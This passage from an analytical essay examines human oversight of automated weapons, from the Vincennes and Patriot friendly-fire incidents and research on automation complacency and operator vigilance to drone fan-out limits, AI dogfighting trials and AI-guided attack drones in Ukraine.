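Fifteen years earlier, the crew of an Aegis cruiser had made nearly the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded.

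Aegis recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian IFF code. Crew members told their captain that it was an F-14 fighter and was descending towards the ship. One operator had also reported a military IFF code. It probably came from another aircraft, because he had left his IFF query aimed at the airport after the airliner had left. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. About seven minutes after it took off, the captain fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

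Fogarty's inquiry concluded that stress and fixation on the task had led the crew to distort the data without realising it. They expected an attack and interpreted what they saw and heard to fit that expectation. At that moment, the computer's readings were more reliable than the crew's judgement.

Better design might have helped the Vincennes crew. The senior officers relied on colleagues to read out altitude from smaller screens because their own large displays did not show it. *Machine Failing* includes the Vincennes case and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns among accidents rooted in software development. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, discusses both under the challenges of human–machine interaction.

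Telling crews to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, does not solve the problem, because the Vincennes crew would have done better to believe the altitude readings, while the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado was too ready to believe the missile symbol. The crews needed a way to tell whether the machine was right, and they had only a minute or a few minutes.

A similar mistake occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected safely. Newdick attributes the loss to a series of errors and misjudgements, and adds that the ship nearly shot down another Super Hornet during the same operation.

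### Complacency in the laboratory

Hawley blames complacency for much of what went wrong with Patriot. The classic evidence that people monitor reliable machines badly comes from an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers who were not pilots used a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They manually tracked a moving target and managed fuel, while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. When the routine missed a malfunction, the volunteer was supposed to notice and correct it.

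Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some volunteers the automated routine always caught 14 of them (87.5 per cent), and for others it always caught 9 (56.25 per cent). For the rest it alternated between these two rates from block to block. Volunteers whose automation had constant reliability detected about 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation varied detected about 82 per cent. The varying automation's average reliability fell between the two constant rates, so average reliability cannot explain the difference, and the variation itself seems to have kept people checking.

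In a second experiment, the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, and they detected nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency in this sense therefore depends largely on how people with several tasks divide their attention, because they neglect the task that seems to need no supervision.

This fits the period after 1991, when the Army came to treat Patriot's software as dependable, but it fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado less well. The volunteers could find each missed malfunction by looking at a gauge, whereas the crew's screen showed a missile and the IFF query had brought no answer. Looking harder at the screen would have revealed little unless they had also waited. The crew had not skipped any check available to them, and "complacent" better describes the commanders who trained them to trust the system.

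The laboratory automation also failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than a weapon an army considers reliable. Patriot's error rate is disputed. A CBS-11 television investigation (2004) reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the 2003 war, which would have given crews good reason to doubt the system. But CBS-11 also reported that both lost jets had appeared as ballistic missiles, which contradicts the British finding on the Tornado, so its other claims need some caution.

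### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the others, which are often the hardest. The operator has to take over when something unusual happens, which requires more skill than routine operation, but the automation has removed the routine work through which people acquire and maintain that skill.

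Bainbridge warned that this problem could stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant can usually draw on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors lack. She therefore thought the most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, might require the greatest investment in training.

If designers install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the operator cannot check in real time whether it is deciding correctly. At most, the operator can judge whether the result looks acceptable. Patriot has an automatic mode because computers decide faster than people, so there is reason to doubt that anyone can supervise that mode.

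She did not test her argument in an experiment, but the Army reported something close to what she predicted. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills for keeping track of everything in the air had "atrophied". Automation was only part of the cause, since the Army had chosen what to train for. But the Army had let practice decline in the part of the job that the software did worst.

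The training that remained made this worse. The Army's own board criticised it for relying on "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. Hawley argues that such drills make operators brittle in the same sense as the software. The crew is needed to handle cases that the stored rules do not cover, but if they are trained only to apply rules, they become a second rule-based system checking the first.

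Hawley opposes removing Patriot's crew, even if it adds little, because the software still cannot handle ambiguous cases by itself. He places Patriot in the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, where the machine is too unreliable to leave alone but automated enough that people supervise it badly. He also warns that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automated one.

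### What Hawley proposed and what the Army adopted

Hawley's first remedy is for users to accept that the system can be wrong and learn from experience when to trust it. By 2017 the Army had accepted this, which he considers perhaps the most important change. Instructors had added incidents like those of 2003 to the training, and taught crews to query the system for evidence for or against its classification. The Army had also increased oversight of engagement decisions.

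On Hawley's account, these changes might well have prevented the loss of the Hornet, because a director who had practised that situation would have known what "ready" meant in automatic mode. They would have helped the Tornado less, because the Patriot crew had one minute, a poor radio link and no transponder signal from the aircraft, and so had little to query. Better training might still have persuaded them to hold fire while the track developed.

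Hawley also wants longer training built around difficult cases, and operators who stay in the job long enough to become expert. The Army had mostly not done this. It had added the new material to old courses without making them much longer, and it still moved people out of crew positions before they were proficient. His last proposal concerns how the Pentagon buys weapons. The Pentagon sets the requirements at the start and tests the nearly finished product at the end, when it is too expensive to change how people and software share the work. He saw the same pattern in the programmes for Patriot's successors.

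Hawley is not confident that even good training would be enough. He writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, and that it may be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision. Training does not remove the boredom of the job, which the general who asked his laboratory to investigate the shootdowns had described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

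Some of the most useful remedies therefore add nothing to the crew's work. The British board thought that the missile criteria should have been much tighter, which would have stopped the computer from mislabelling the Tornado. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command asked for a cockpit warning whenever the IFF failed and a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was implementing the recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had performed badly in exercises for years. It also called for safe return corridors for aircraft and better sharing of radar data. These measures give both the software and the crew better evidence.

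The most drastic change of 2003 came after the Hornet was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request approval, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the rule's consequences were never tested. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

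The Patriot batteries did not fire again in that war, so the absence of further shootdowns is weak evidence that the other reforms worked. Hawley's observations of later software tests are more informative. Crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script and they faced something they had not trained for.

TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History* describes how Patriot crews defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in June 2025. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked his audience to imagine the tactical director as a first lieutenant of 25 or 26 who had spent years deployed in the region, waiting for an attack that might never come. Automatic fire is best suited to defending against a salvo of ballistic missiles, but the same lieutenant would also have to recognise a friendly jet with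 a broken transponder.

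## Uncrewed aircraft: bored operators and the move to directing many aircraft

Like Patriot crews, who wait for an attack that may never come, the crews of uncrewed aircraft spend much of their working time waiting. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* describes shifts of up to 12 hours on the MQ-1 Predator, an armed aircraft that US crews flew by remote control. The operator mostly watched while automated systems kept the aircraft running. Cummings told MIT News that a crew might keep an aircraft over a house and wait for someone to come in or out.

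In such a job, automation has taken over most of the skill-based task of flying. The crew has to notice rare events and work out what they mean, but people are bad at watching for rare events for hours.

### What watching does to people

The classic evidence comes from the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, he began his work in 1943 by asking why British operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radars. In experiments he published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in small steps and had to report when it occasionally made a double step.

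Detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour watch. A double step needs no interpretation, so the difficulty of the judgement cannot explain the decline. Mackworth also found that people did better with shorter watches, breaks and feedback on their performance, and for a short time after taking amphetamines.

This decline is called the vigilance decrement. According to another review, *The vigilance decrement*, most early researchers measured it by counting missed targets, while a few also timed responses and found that they slowed. Both measures matter for an armed aircraft, because an operator who misses a child entering a building, or notices the child ten seconds late, may fail to stop a strike in time.

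Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Some think monotony leaves the mind with too little to do, so attention drifts, which suggests giving a bored operator more work. Others think sustained watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource, which suggests giving the operator a rest.

### Predator crews in 2005

In *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (2006), Tvaryanas, Lopez and colleagues studied Predator crews during real missions supporting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They tested 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence personnel at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in April and May 2005. Ninety-two per cent of the pilots rated their work at least moderately boring, compared with 62 per cent of the sensor operators, who control the cameras.

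The crews also took a reaction-time test before and after a shift. Their average reaction time was 10.9 per cent longer afterwards. Their fastest responses slowed by 7.1 per cent and their slowest tenth by 17.8 per cent. An operator can therefore seem alert most of the time and still respond late to an important event.

The crews were also very tired, so fatigue was another possible cause. Just over half met the survey criteria for a sleep disorder caused by shift work, compared with about 7 per cent of a reference group from AWACS radar aircraft. Crew members who found the work more boring reacted more slowly, but they were already slower before the shift began, and their boredom did not predict how much they slowed during it. Fatigue could have made the work seem duller and slowed their reactions.

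The pilots also flew a simulated manoeuvre before and after their shifts. Their control of airspeed got worse, while their control of altitude improved slightly, perhaps through practice. The display showed how fast altitude and heading were changing, so pilots could simply correct any deviation, but they had to work out the rate of change in airspeed themselves. Tvaryanas and colleagues suggest that fatigue did more damage to this more complex task. They also found the simulator results hard to interpret, so there is only tentative evidence that fatigue impairs reasoning before it impairs manual control.

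The study was small and had to take its comparison groups from other research, but its 28 participants were a large fraction of the Air Force's Predator crew members supporting the two wars. A greater limitation is that the reaction test did not measure whether anyone missed something in the video. An earlier Army simulation, which Tvaryanas and colleagues cite, came closer to measuring this. Operators on flights of 8 to 10 hours became worse at detecting and recognising targets at night, while those on 3-hour flights did not.

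A 2005 Pentagon plan claimed that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance", because a fresh crew can take over while the aircraft stays in the air. This is true, but continuous flying also meant that crews worked rotating shifts, which explains much of their fatigue.

### Four hours with four vehicles

How bored operators spend their time is easier to observe in a laboratory. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours, with a request for input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart's thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), which Cummings supervised, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

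Each of the 30 participants had supervisory control of four vehicles, one of them armed, and a goal-based task of finding, tracking and destroying targets. Participants marked places to search on a map but did not steer the vehicles; planning software decided which vehicle would go to each place. At the set intervals the software proposed a new schedule, which the participant could edit or accept. Participants also had to identify each target and approve every weapon launch.

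Hart deliberately made the session dull. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only four targets appeared, one each hour. Three participants at a time sat in a mock command centre with food, magazines, their phones and a spare screen with internet access, while a camera recorded them.

On average, they were distracted 44 per cent of the time, meaning they were not looking at the simulation at all. They gave it their full attention 34 per cent of the time and watched it while doing something else for the remaining 22 per cent. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off.

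The operators also made work for themselves. Required tasks took less than 2 per cent of their time, but they spent about 11 per cent of it interacting with the software, for example by requesting new schedules or adding searches. Those prompted every half-hour were about as busy as those prompted every ten minutes, so changing the number of prompts may have little effect on an operator's workload.

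The best performer paid the most attention, focusing on the simulation for 75 per cent of the session and getting distracted for only 12 per cent. The second-best scored only 1 per cent lower, though Cummings and colleagues report that he was distracted for almost a third of the time. According to Hart, he spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant and turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the session.

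Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. That seems possible, but the experiment did not assign anyone to a switching strategy. The researchers identified it afterwards in a few people who had done well. The woman on the other side of the political argument also looked away from it regularly, but at a project on her laptop, and she was not among the top performers. Across all 30 participants, those who paid more attention tended to score higher, although the relationship was weak.

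Looking away also mattered little in the simulation, because vehicles took an hour to cross the map. Someone who checks the screen 42 times an hour looks away for up to a minute and a half at a time. In that time, a man leaving a house could get into a car and be out of sight.

Hart compared these results with those from an earlier, busier version of the simulation. The boring version produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, and five destroyed neither. A commander who relies on whoever is on shift might care more about those five than about the average score.

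### How many aircraft one person can direct

Hart notes that the military used a team of people to operate each uncrewed vehicle and wanted one person to control several instead. This is a reason to delegate that has little to do with boredom. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) lists the ability to increase mass on the battlefield "increasingly independent of the numbers and locations of human combatants" among the greatest advantages of AI and robotics. Buying more aircraft does not provide that independence if each one needs its own crew.

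The second reason in the same document is that a vehicle that does more by itself needs less remote control, so it uses less radio bandwidth and is less affected when an enemy interferes with the signal. This matters even more for small attack drones. Neither reason requires the software to have better judgement than a person.

Researchers who study the control of robots have a simple formula, known as fan-out, for the number of vehicles one person can handle:

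**vehicles per operator = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time**

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before moving on. Suppose a vehicle can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. The cycle lasts 80 seconds, so one operator can deal with four vehicles in turn before the first needs attention again.

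An operator who spends 20 seconds on each of 40 vehicles in turn takes 800 seconds to complete a cycle. Each vehicle must therefore run unattended for 780 seconds, or 13 minutes. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers 78 kilometres in that time.

An instruction such as "turn left and climb to 3,000 metres" will not keep an aircraft usefully occupied for 13 minutes. The operator could enter a long list of steps in advance, but the list would work only if nothing unexpected happened. A longer-lasting instruction has to be more like "search this valley for launchers, stay away from the town, and come back when fuel is low". An operator directing many vehicles is therefore under pressure to give goals instead of steps, whether or not the software is good at pursuing them.

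Shortening the interactions can also raise the number of vehicles to 40. If each vehicle still needs attention after 60 seconds, the operator can handle 40 by spending about a second and a half on each. That might be long enough to press "approve", but not to examine an image and decide whether the software has identified a target correctly. Two systems with the same fan-out can therefore leave very different amounts of judgement to the operator.

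The real limits are lower than those the formula gives, partly because it leaves the operator no slack and assumes that switching between vehicles takes no time. If an operator needs 10 seconds to remember what a vehicle was doing, each interaction takes 30 seconds, and the limit falls from four vehicles to three in the first example and to 27 in the 40-vehicle example.

The fan-out formula works if vehicles need attention at evenly spaced times. If two need it at once, one has to wait, and it may waste fuel or lose its target in the meantime. Cummings and Mitchell added such delays to the calculation in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), and the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by up to 67 per cent. The main cause of delay was the operator not realising that an aircraft needed attention. A bored operator is likely to notice later,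 so the vigilance research is also relevant to how many aircraft one operator can direct.

In combat, aircraft also tend to need attention at the same time, because one event can affect many of them. Suppose an operator has ten aircraft that each normally need 20 seconds of attention every 800 seconds. The operator is busy only a quarter of the time and may well become bored. Then an unexpected air-defence radar switches on, and all ten aircraft need a decision. The operator has to make ten decisions in a row after a quiet hour, and the last aircraft waits three minutes for its turn. Average workload is a poor guide to staffing, because one operator is more than enough for most of the shift but cannot keep up when many aircraft need decisions at once.

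Hart's experiment suggests a partial solution. Her participants gave tasks to the group of vehicles, and the planner divided the work. In the same way, the operator of the ten aircraft could give one order to avoid the radar and let the software find new routes for all of them. Workload would then depend less on the number of aircraft than on the number of separate decisions, but one mistaken order would affect all ten aircraft.

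### Combat aircraft, from manoeuvres to missions

An aircraft can usually wait a minute for its operator while circling over a house, but not in a dogfight. Close combat is still fairly natural to automate, because much of it is fast manoeuvring and aiming, which are skill-based.

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters armed only with guns. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five rounds to none. It had learned by trial and error over a great many simulated fights.

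The contest favoured the program in several ways. The program received its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from its sensors. It also made aggressive head-on gun attacks of a kind that Air Force training rules restrict because of the risk of collision. It did not have to determine whether the other aircraft was an enemy or whether to fight it. The task was goal-based in a narrow sense because the program chose its own manoeuvres, but the organisers had already settled everything that required knowledge of the wider situation.

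DARPA and the Air Force then moved the work to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots were on board the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not say which aircraft won.

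Moving from winning in a simulator to flying safely near another aircraft took the programme 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The software also had to obey safety rules that did not apply in the 2020 contest. The result is good evidence that a machine can perform the skill-based part of air combat in a real jet. This evidence is newer than what Cummings had in 2017, when she doubted that machines could do much beyond skills and rules, but it does not contradict her, because a dogfight against an opponent that somebody else has chosen is still mostly skill.

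DARPA wanted to change the pilot's job by having software handle the split-second manoeuvring while the pilot commanded a wider battle that included uncrewed aircraft. The US Air Force is trying to build such aircraft in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. These jets are meant to fly with crewed fighters, carry missiles or sensors, and cost less than the fighters.

In 2024 the Air Force chose two companies to build the first prototypes. General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A in August 2025, and Anduril flew its YFQ-44A that October. Anduril said its aircraft flew semi-autonomously from the start, with a person supervising instead of steering with a stick and throttle. The Air Force buys mission software separately from the aircraft so it can replace one without the other. In February 2026 General Atomics reported that a YFQ-42A flying with Collins Aerospace mission software carried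 out commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours.

These flights tested whether the aircraft could follow a person's commands without being steered, which is a modest kind of goal-based task. A company's statement that its aircraft followed the commands accurately is little evidence of how much the commands left the aircraft to decide. Tests in which a pilot directs such aircraft from a cockpit have also been limited. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone that stood in for a CCA.

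An Australian test in December 2025 shows how a weapon launch might work. An MQ-28, an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, flew itself into position and destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. A crewed fighter supplied targeting data, and the crew of a radar aircraft authorised the shot. Everyone involved knew what the target was.

| Project | Software's part | Kind of task | People's part |
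|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Manoeuvred and aimed in a simulator | Skill, with a narrow goal | Set the opponent and the rules |
| X-62A, 2022–2023 | Manoeuvred a real jet near another | Skill, within safety rules | Could take over at any time |
| CCA prototypes, 2025 to early 2026 | Flew the aircraft and carried out commands | Skill and rule, with some choice of means | Gave the commands and supervised |
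| CCA as planned | Would pursue a mission alongside a fighter | Goal | Would direct the mission and authorise weapons |

The last row describes an ambition. Air Force officials have said that a person will decide when these aircraft use their weapons, but a pilot making that decision will need time to understand what each aircraft has found.

Early plans assumed two CCAs for each of 500 fighters, far fewer than 40 vehicles per person, but a fighter pilot also has his own aircraft to fly. If the pilot can spare a tenth of his attention and each CCA needs 20 seconds at a time, attending to both takes 40 seconds out of every 400. Each CCA must then run alone for 380 seconds, or more than six minutes, and much can change in a fight in that time. Even two aircraft therefore need goals, and they may need enough judgement to recognise that a goal no longer makes sense, an ability that none of the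 dogfights tested.

### More automation or more work

Militaries can respond to bored operators by automating more of the job or by giving them more to do. Automating more seems sensible for tasks a machine does reliably, such as holding altitude, where a person watching adds no benefit. But unless the machine can take over the whole job, operators will need to intervene less often, and Mackworth's results suggest that they will then miss a larger share of the times they are needed. The usual next step is to give each operator more aircraft, which fills the time but may interrupt them with several problems at once.

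Hart's experiment gives some support for giving operators more to do. Participants who interacted more with the software found and destroyed targets more effectively, but they were worse at tracking targets once they had found them. Each extra percentage point of time spent interacting was associated with a drop of about 0.6 percentage points in the time that targets were tracked, because the planner tracked best when people watched it without interfering. Extra work can therefore make tracking worse even if it makes the operator more alert.

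Hart suggests adjusting the operator's workload by having the machine hand tasks back in quiet periods and take them over in busy ones. She did not test this. It could help with both boredom and overload, but the machine would have to take over tasks just as an emergency began, when the operator most needs to know which tasks the machine is doing.

A simpler idea is to send alerts that draw the operator's attention back to the screen. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. Each participant completed two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but perhaps not those who could concentrate without help, so sending everyone the same alerts could annoy the best operators.

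Choosing different operators also has a drawback. MIT News reports that conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the boredom experiment, but Cummings thought that conscientious people might also hesitate when they had to fire. Hesitation would be a fault in some cases but not in others. For example, the Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado would have done better to hesitate.

Shorter watches and breaks are the remedy with the longest record. Mackworth found that they helped, and they should help whether boredom or mental exhaustion causes the decline. They are also the least attractive remedy to a military that is short of operators. If two people take turns supervising eight aircraft, the real ratio is four aircraft per person, and some of the staff savings that justified the automation disappear.

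Theunissen and Suarez argue in a chapter of *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, that high autonomy is not necessarily desirable for many tasks and that the best solutions combine human and machine control. For the crew watching the house, the most useful work to give back is probably knowledge-based, such as comparing today's visitors with last week's or deciding in advance what would justify calling off a strike. Unlike busywork, this keeps the operator thinking about the same questions an emergency would raise. A fighter pilot with two CCAs already has too much to do, so the case for automating more is stronger, provided the aircraft can do something safe when the pilot is too busy to answer.

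## Attack drones in Ukraine: from following a chosen target to finding one

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually controls only one aircraft, but often loses contact with it just before it reaches its target. Many of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which carry an explosive charge and send live video to a pilot, who steers them into the target by radio. Jamming drowns out the radio link with a stronger signal, which can cut off the video, the pilot's commands, or both. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both armies jam so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before reaching their targets.

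### Why jamming moves work on board

A drone that loses its link to the operator must rely on its own software, so how much a military has to delegate depends on where the link fails. According to Janes, a defence publisher, the Ukrainian deputy minister Oleksandr Bornyakov said that operators typically choose a target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, which is also the range at which Russian battlefield jammers tend to work. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, it needs 25 seconds to arrive, and a truck moving at 10 metres per second will travel 250 metres in that time. The drone has to correct its own course to follow the truck, but a person has already chosen the truck as the target.

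If the link fails much earlier, before anyone has seen a target, the drone can still fly to fixed coordinates. That is enough to hit a fuel depot, but to hit a truck, the drone would have to find one itself. Jamming that covers more of the flight therefore creates pressure to let the drone choose the target as well as steer.

There are reasons besides jamming to delegate guidance to the drone. A hill can block the signal as the drone descends, and a drone that has no link does not reveal its operator's position. On-board guidance also helps less skilled pilots hit targets.

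Armies can also avoid jamming without automating more of the drone's task. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which keeps the pilot in control until impact, but the cable limits where the drone can go. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that both sides had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. Where a cable cannot reach and jamming blocks the pilot's commands, though, even a mediocre onboard program can be more useful than an excellent pilot.

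### Holding, recognising and searching

Holding a target is the simplest job to move on board the drone. The pilot finds a vehicle in the video and marks it, and software steers the drone towards it even if the link to the pilot fails. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. It is a form of terminal guidance, a skill-based task that homing weapons have performed since the 1940s, except that the drone follows a shape in a picture. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle but turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

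Separate software recognises classes of target, labelling objects in the image as tanks, artillery, other vehicles or infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), citing a CSIS report, says the range of this software has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in the best conditions. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that only sentry guns used such software to detect people.

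A pilot can still choose the target when software only recognises and labels objects, but the decision may become mainly whether to accept a label. At a kilometre, a vehicle may be a small smudge on a poor video feed, and a pilot who approves the label "tank" may have little other evidence that it is one.

A drone that searches an area and attacks without a link combines the other two functions, with no pilot choosing the target in between. A person sets the area and the classes of target, and the drone attacks whatever it finds that fits, which makes this a goal-based task. According to Hindustan Times, this kind of drone and the kind that follows a chosen target can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final decision.

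That makes it hard to classify a drone from a public description. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites Nick Brown, an analyst at Janes, who told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them". His description fits drones that do recognition and terminal guidance while an operator confirms each target over a link, but it also fits drones that search and attack by themselves, with nobody confirming the targets.

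### Hit rates

The best-known figures come from the CSIS report, which found that on-board guidance raised the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. These numbers are consistent, since a crew needs on average about eight drones per hit at a hit rate of 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. But CSIS drew on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, who may remember successes better than failures, and some of whom sell the technology.

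The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian manufacturer that sells a guidance module for other firms' drones, makes the more modest claim that its module multiplies hit rates by two to five and adds 10 to 20 per cent to a drone's cost. Its chief executive had earlier claimed an improvement of two to four times, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones and They're Already Winning*. These multipliers are hard to interpret without a starting hit rate, because a crew that already hits 40 per cent of the time cannot improve by more than two and a half times. Even if the claims are inflated, an army has good reason to buy the module, because doubling the hit rate would cut the cost of each hit by 40 to 45 per cent.

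Small tests provide some support. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the first ten launches in one unit's trial of the module all hit their targets. A drone that hits three times out of four would hit ten times in a row in about one of every 18 such trials, so this result does not show that the drone nearly always hits.

In September 2026 the Ukrainian government tested drones from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. LB.ua (2026) reports that passing required two hits in three attempts and that six of the seven passed. The test was fairly lenient, since a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. Because the scenario involved only one kind of target, it could not show whether a drone that can catch a moving vehicle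 can also tell that vehicle from an ambulance.

### Extent of use

According to CSIS, Ukraine's armed forces bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to half of one per cent of the about two million drones of all kinds the country produced that year. Use has clearly grown since then, but it is hard to say by how much.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (September 2026) that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) cites a ministry figure of more than three million strike-mission reports filed by drone operators between March and the end of September, or roughly 430,000 a month. A rise from 1,000 to 10,000 AI-guided strikes a month would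 bring them to about 2 per cent of that monthly total, while a rise from 10,000 to 100,000 would bring them to nearly a quarter.

As units began using Mission Control, the military's system for recording mission results, the number of missions it recorded each month grew more than ninefold over the same nine months, according to the same article. If the ministry counted AI-guided strikes from these records, much of the tenfold increase could come from better record-keeping rather than from more strikes.

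None of these figures separates drones that follow a chosen target from drones that choose their own. CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons in use on the Ukrainian battlefield. However, in her policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) cites earlier reports of Ukrainian loitering munitions that attacked without human approval in the last stage of flight, but does not say how often this happened. Two later news stories contain more specific claims.

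### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers about two years earlier. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He said a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their recognition software found in the area. The operators had no video and could not intervene.

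The evidence for this is thin. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, and he did not name the unit. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* adds that his current company took no part, although he said he had first-hand information about the project. He said the test took place during Ukrainian counteroffensive operations. Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, so "two years ago" may be approximate.

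No video of the attack exists. After the test, the unit flew piloted drones over the area, and their operators saw what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers and one truck". The unit inferred from this scene that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers. This is plausible if someone had inspected the area shortly before, but artillery and other drones also kill people on a front line, and nobody has published a before-and-after comparison. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) sensibly qualifies the story with "if true".

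Even if every detail is right, the test does not support the claim that everything in the area would be dead. Hitting two soldiers and a truck could have taken as few as one to three of the ten drones, and there is no public record of what the others hit or of who or what in the area survived. UNIAN, relaying an Ars Technica article, notes that it is unclear how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots.

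### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The other case has much better evidence, though not all of it concerns the drone that killed people. On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

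The New York Times published its investigation on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, explains why Ukrainian investigators think no person was directing the drones. The wreckage contained cameras and small commercial computers but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the drones in the group was transmitting. One computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could read its contents. They found terrain images for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone was meant to recognise and attack.

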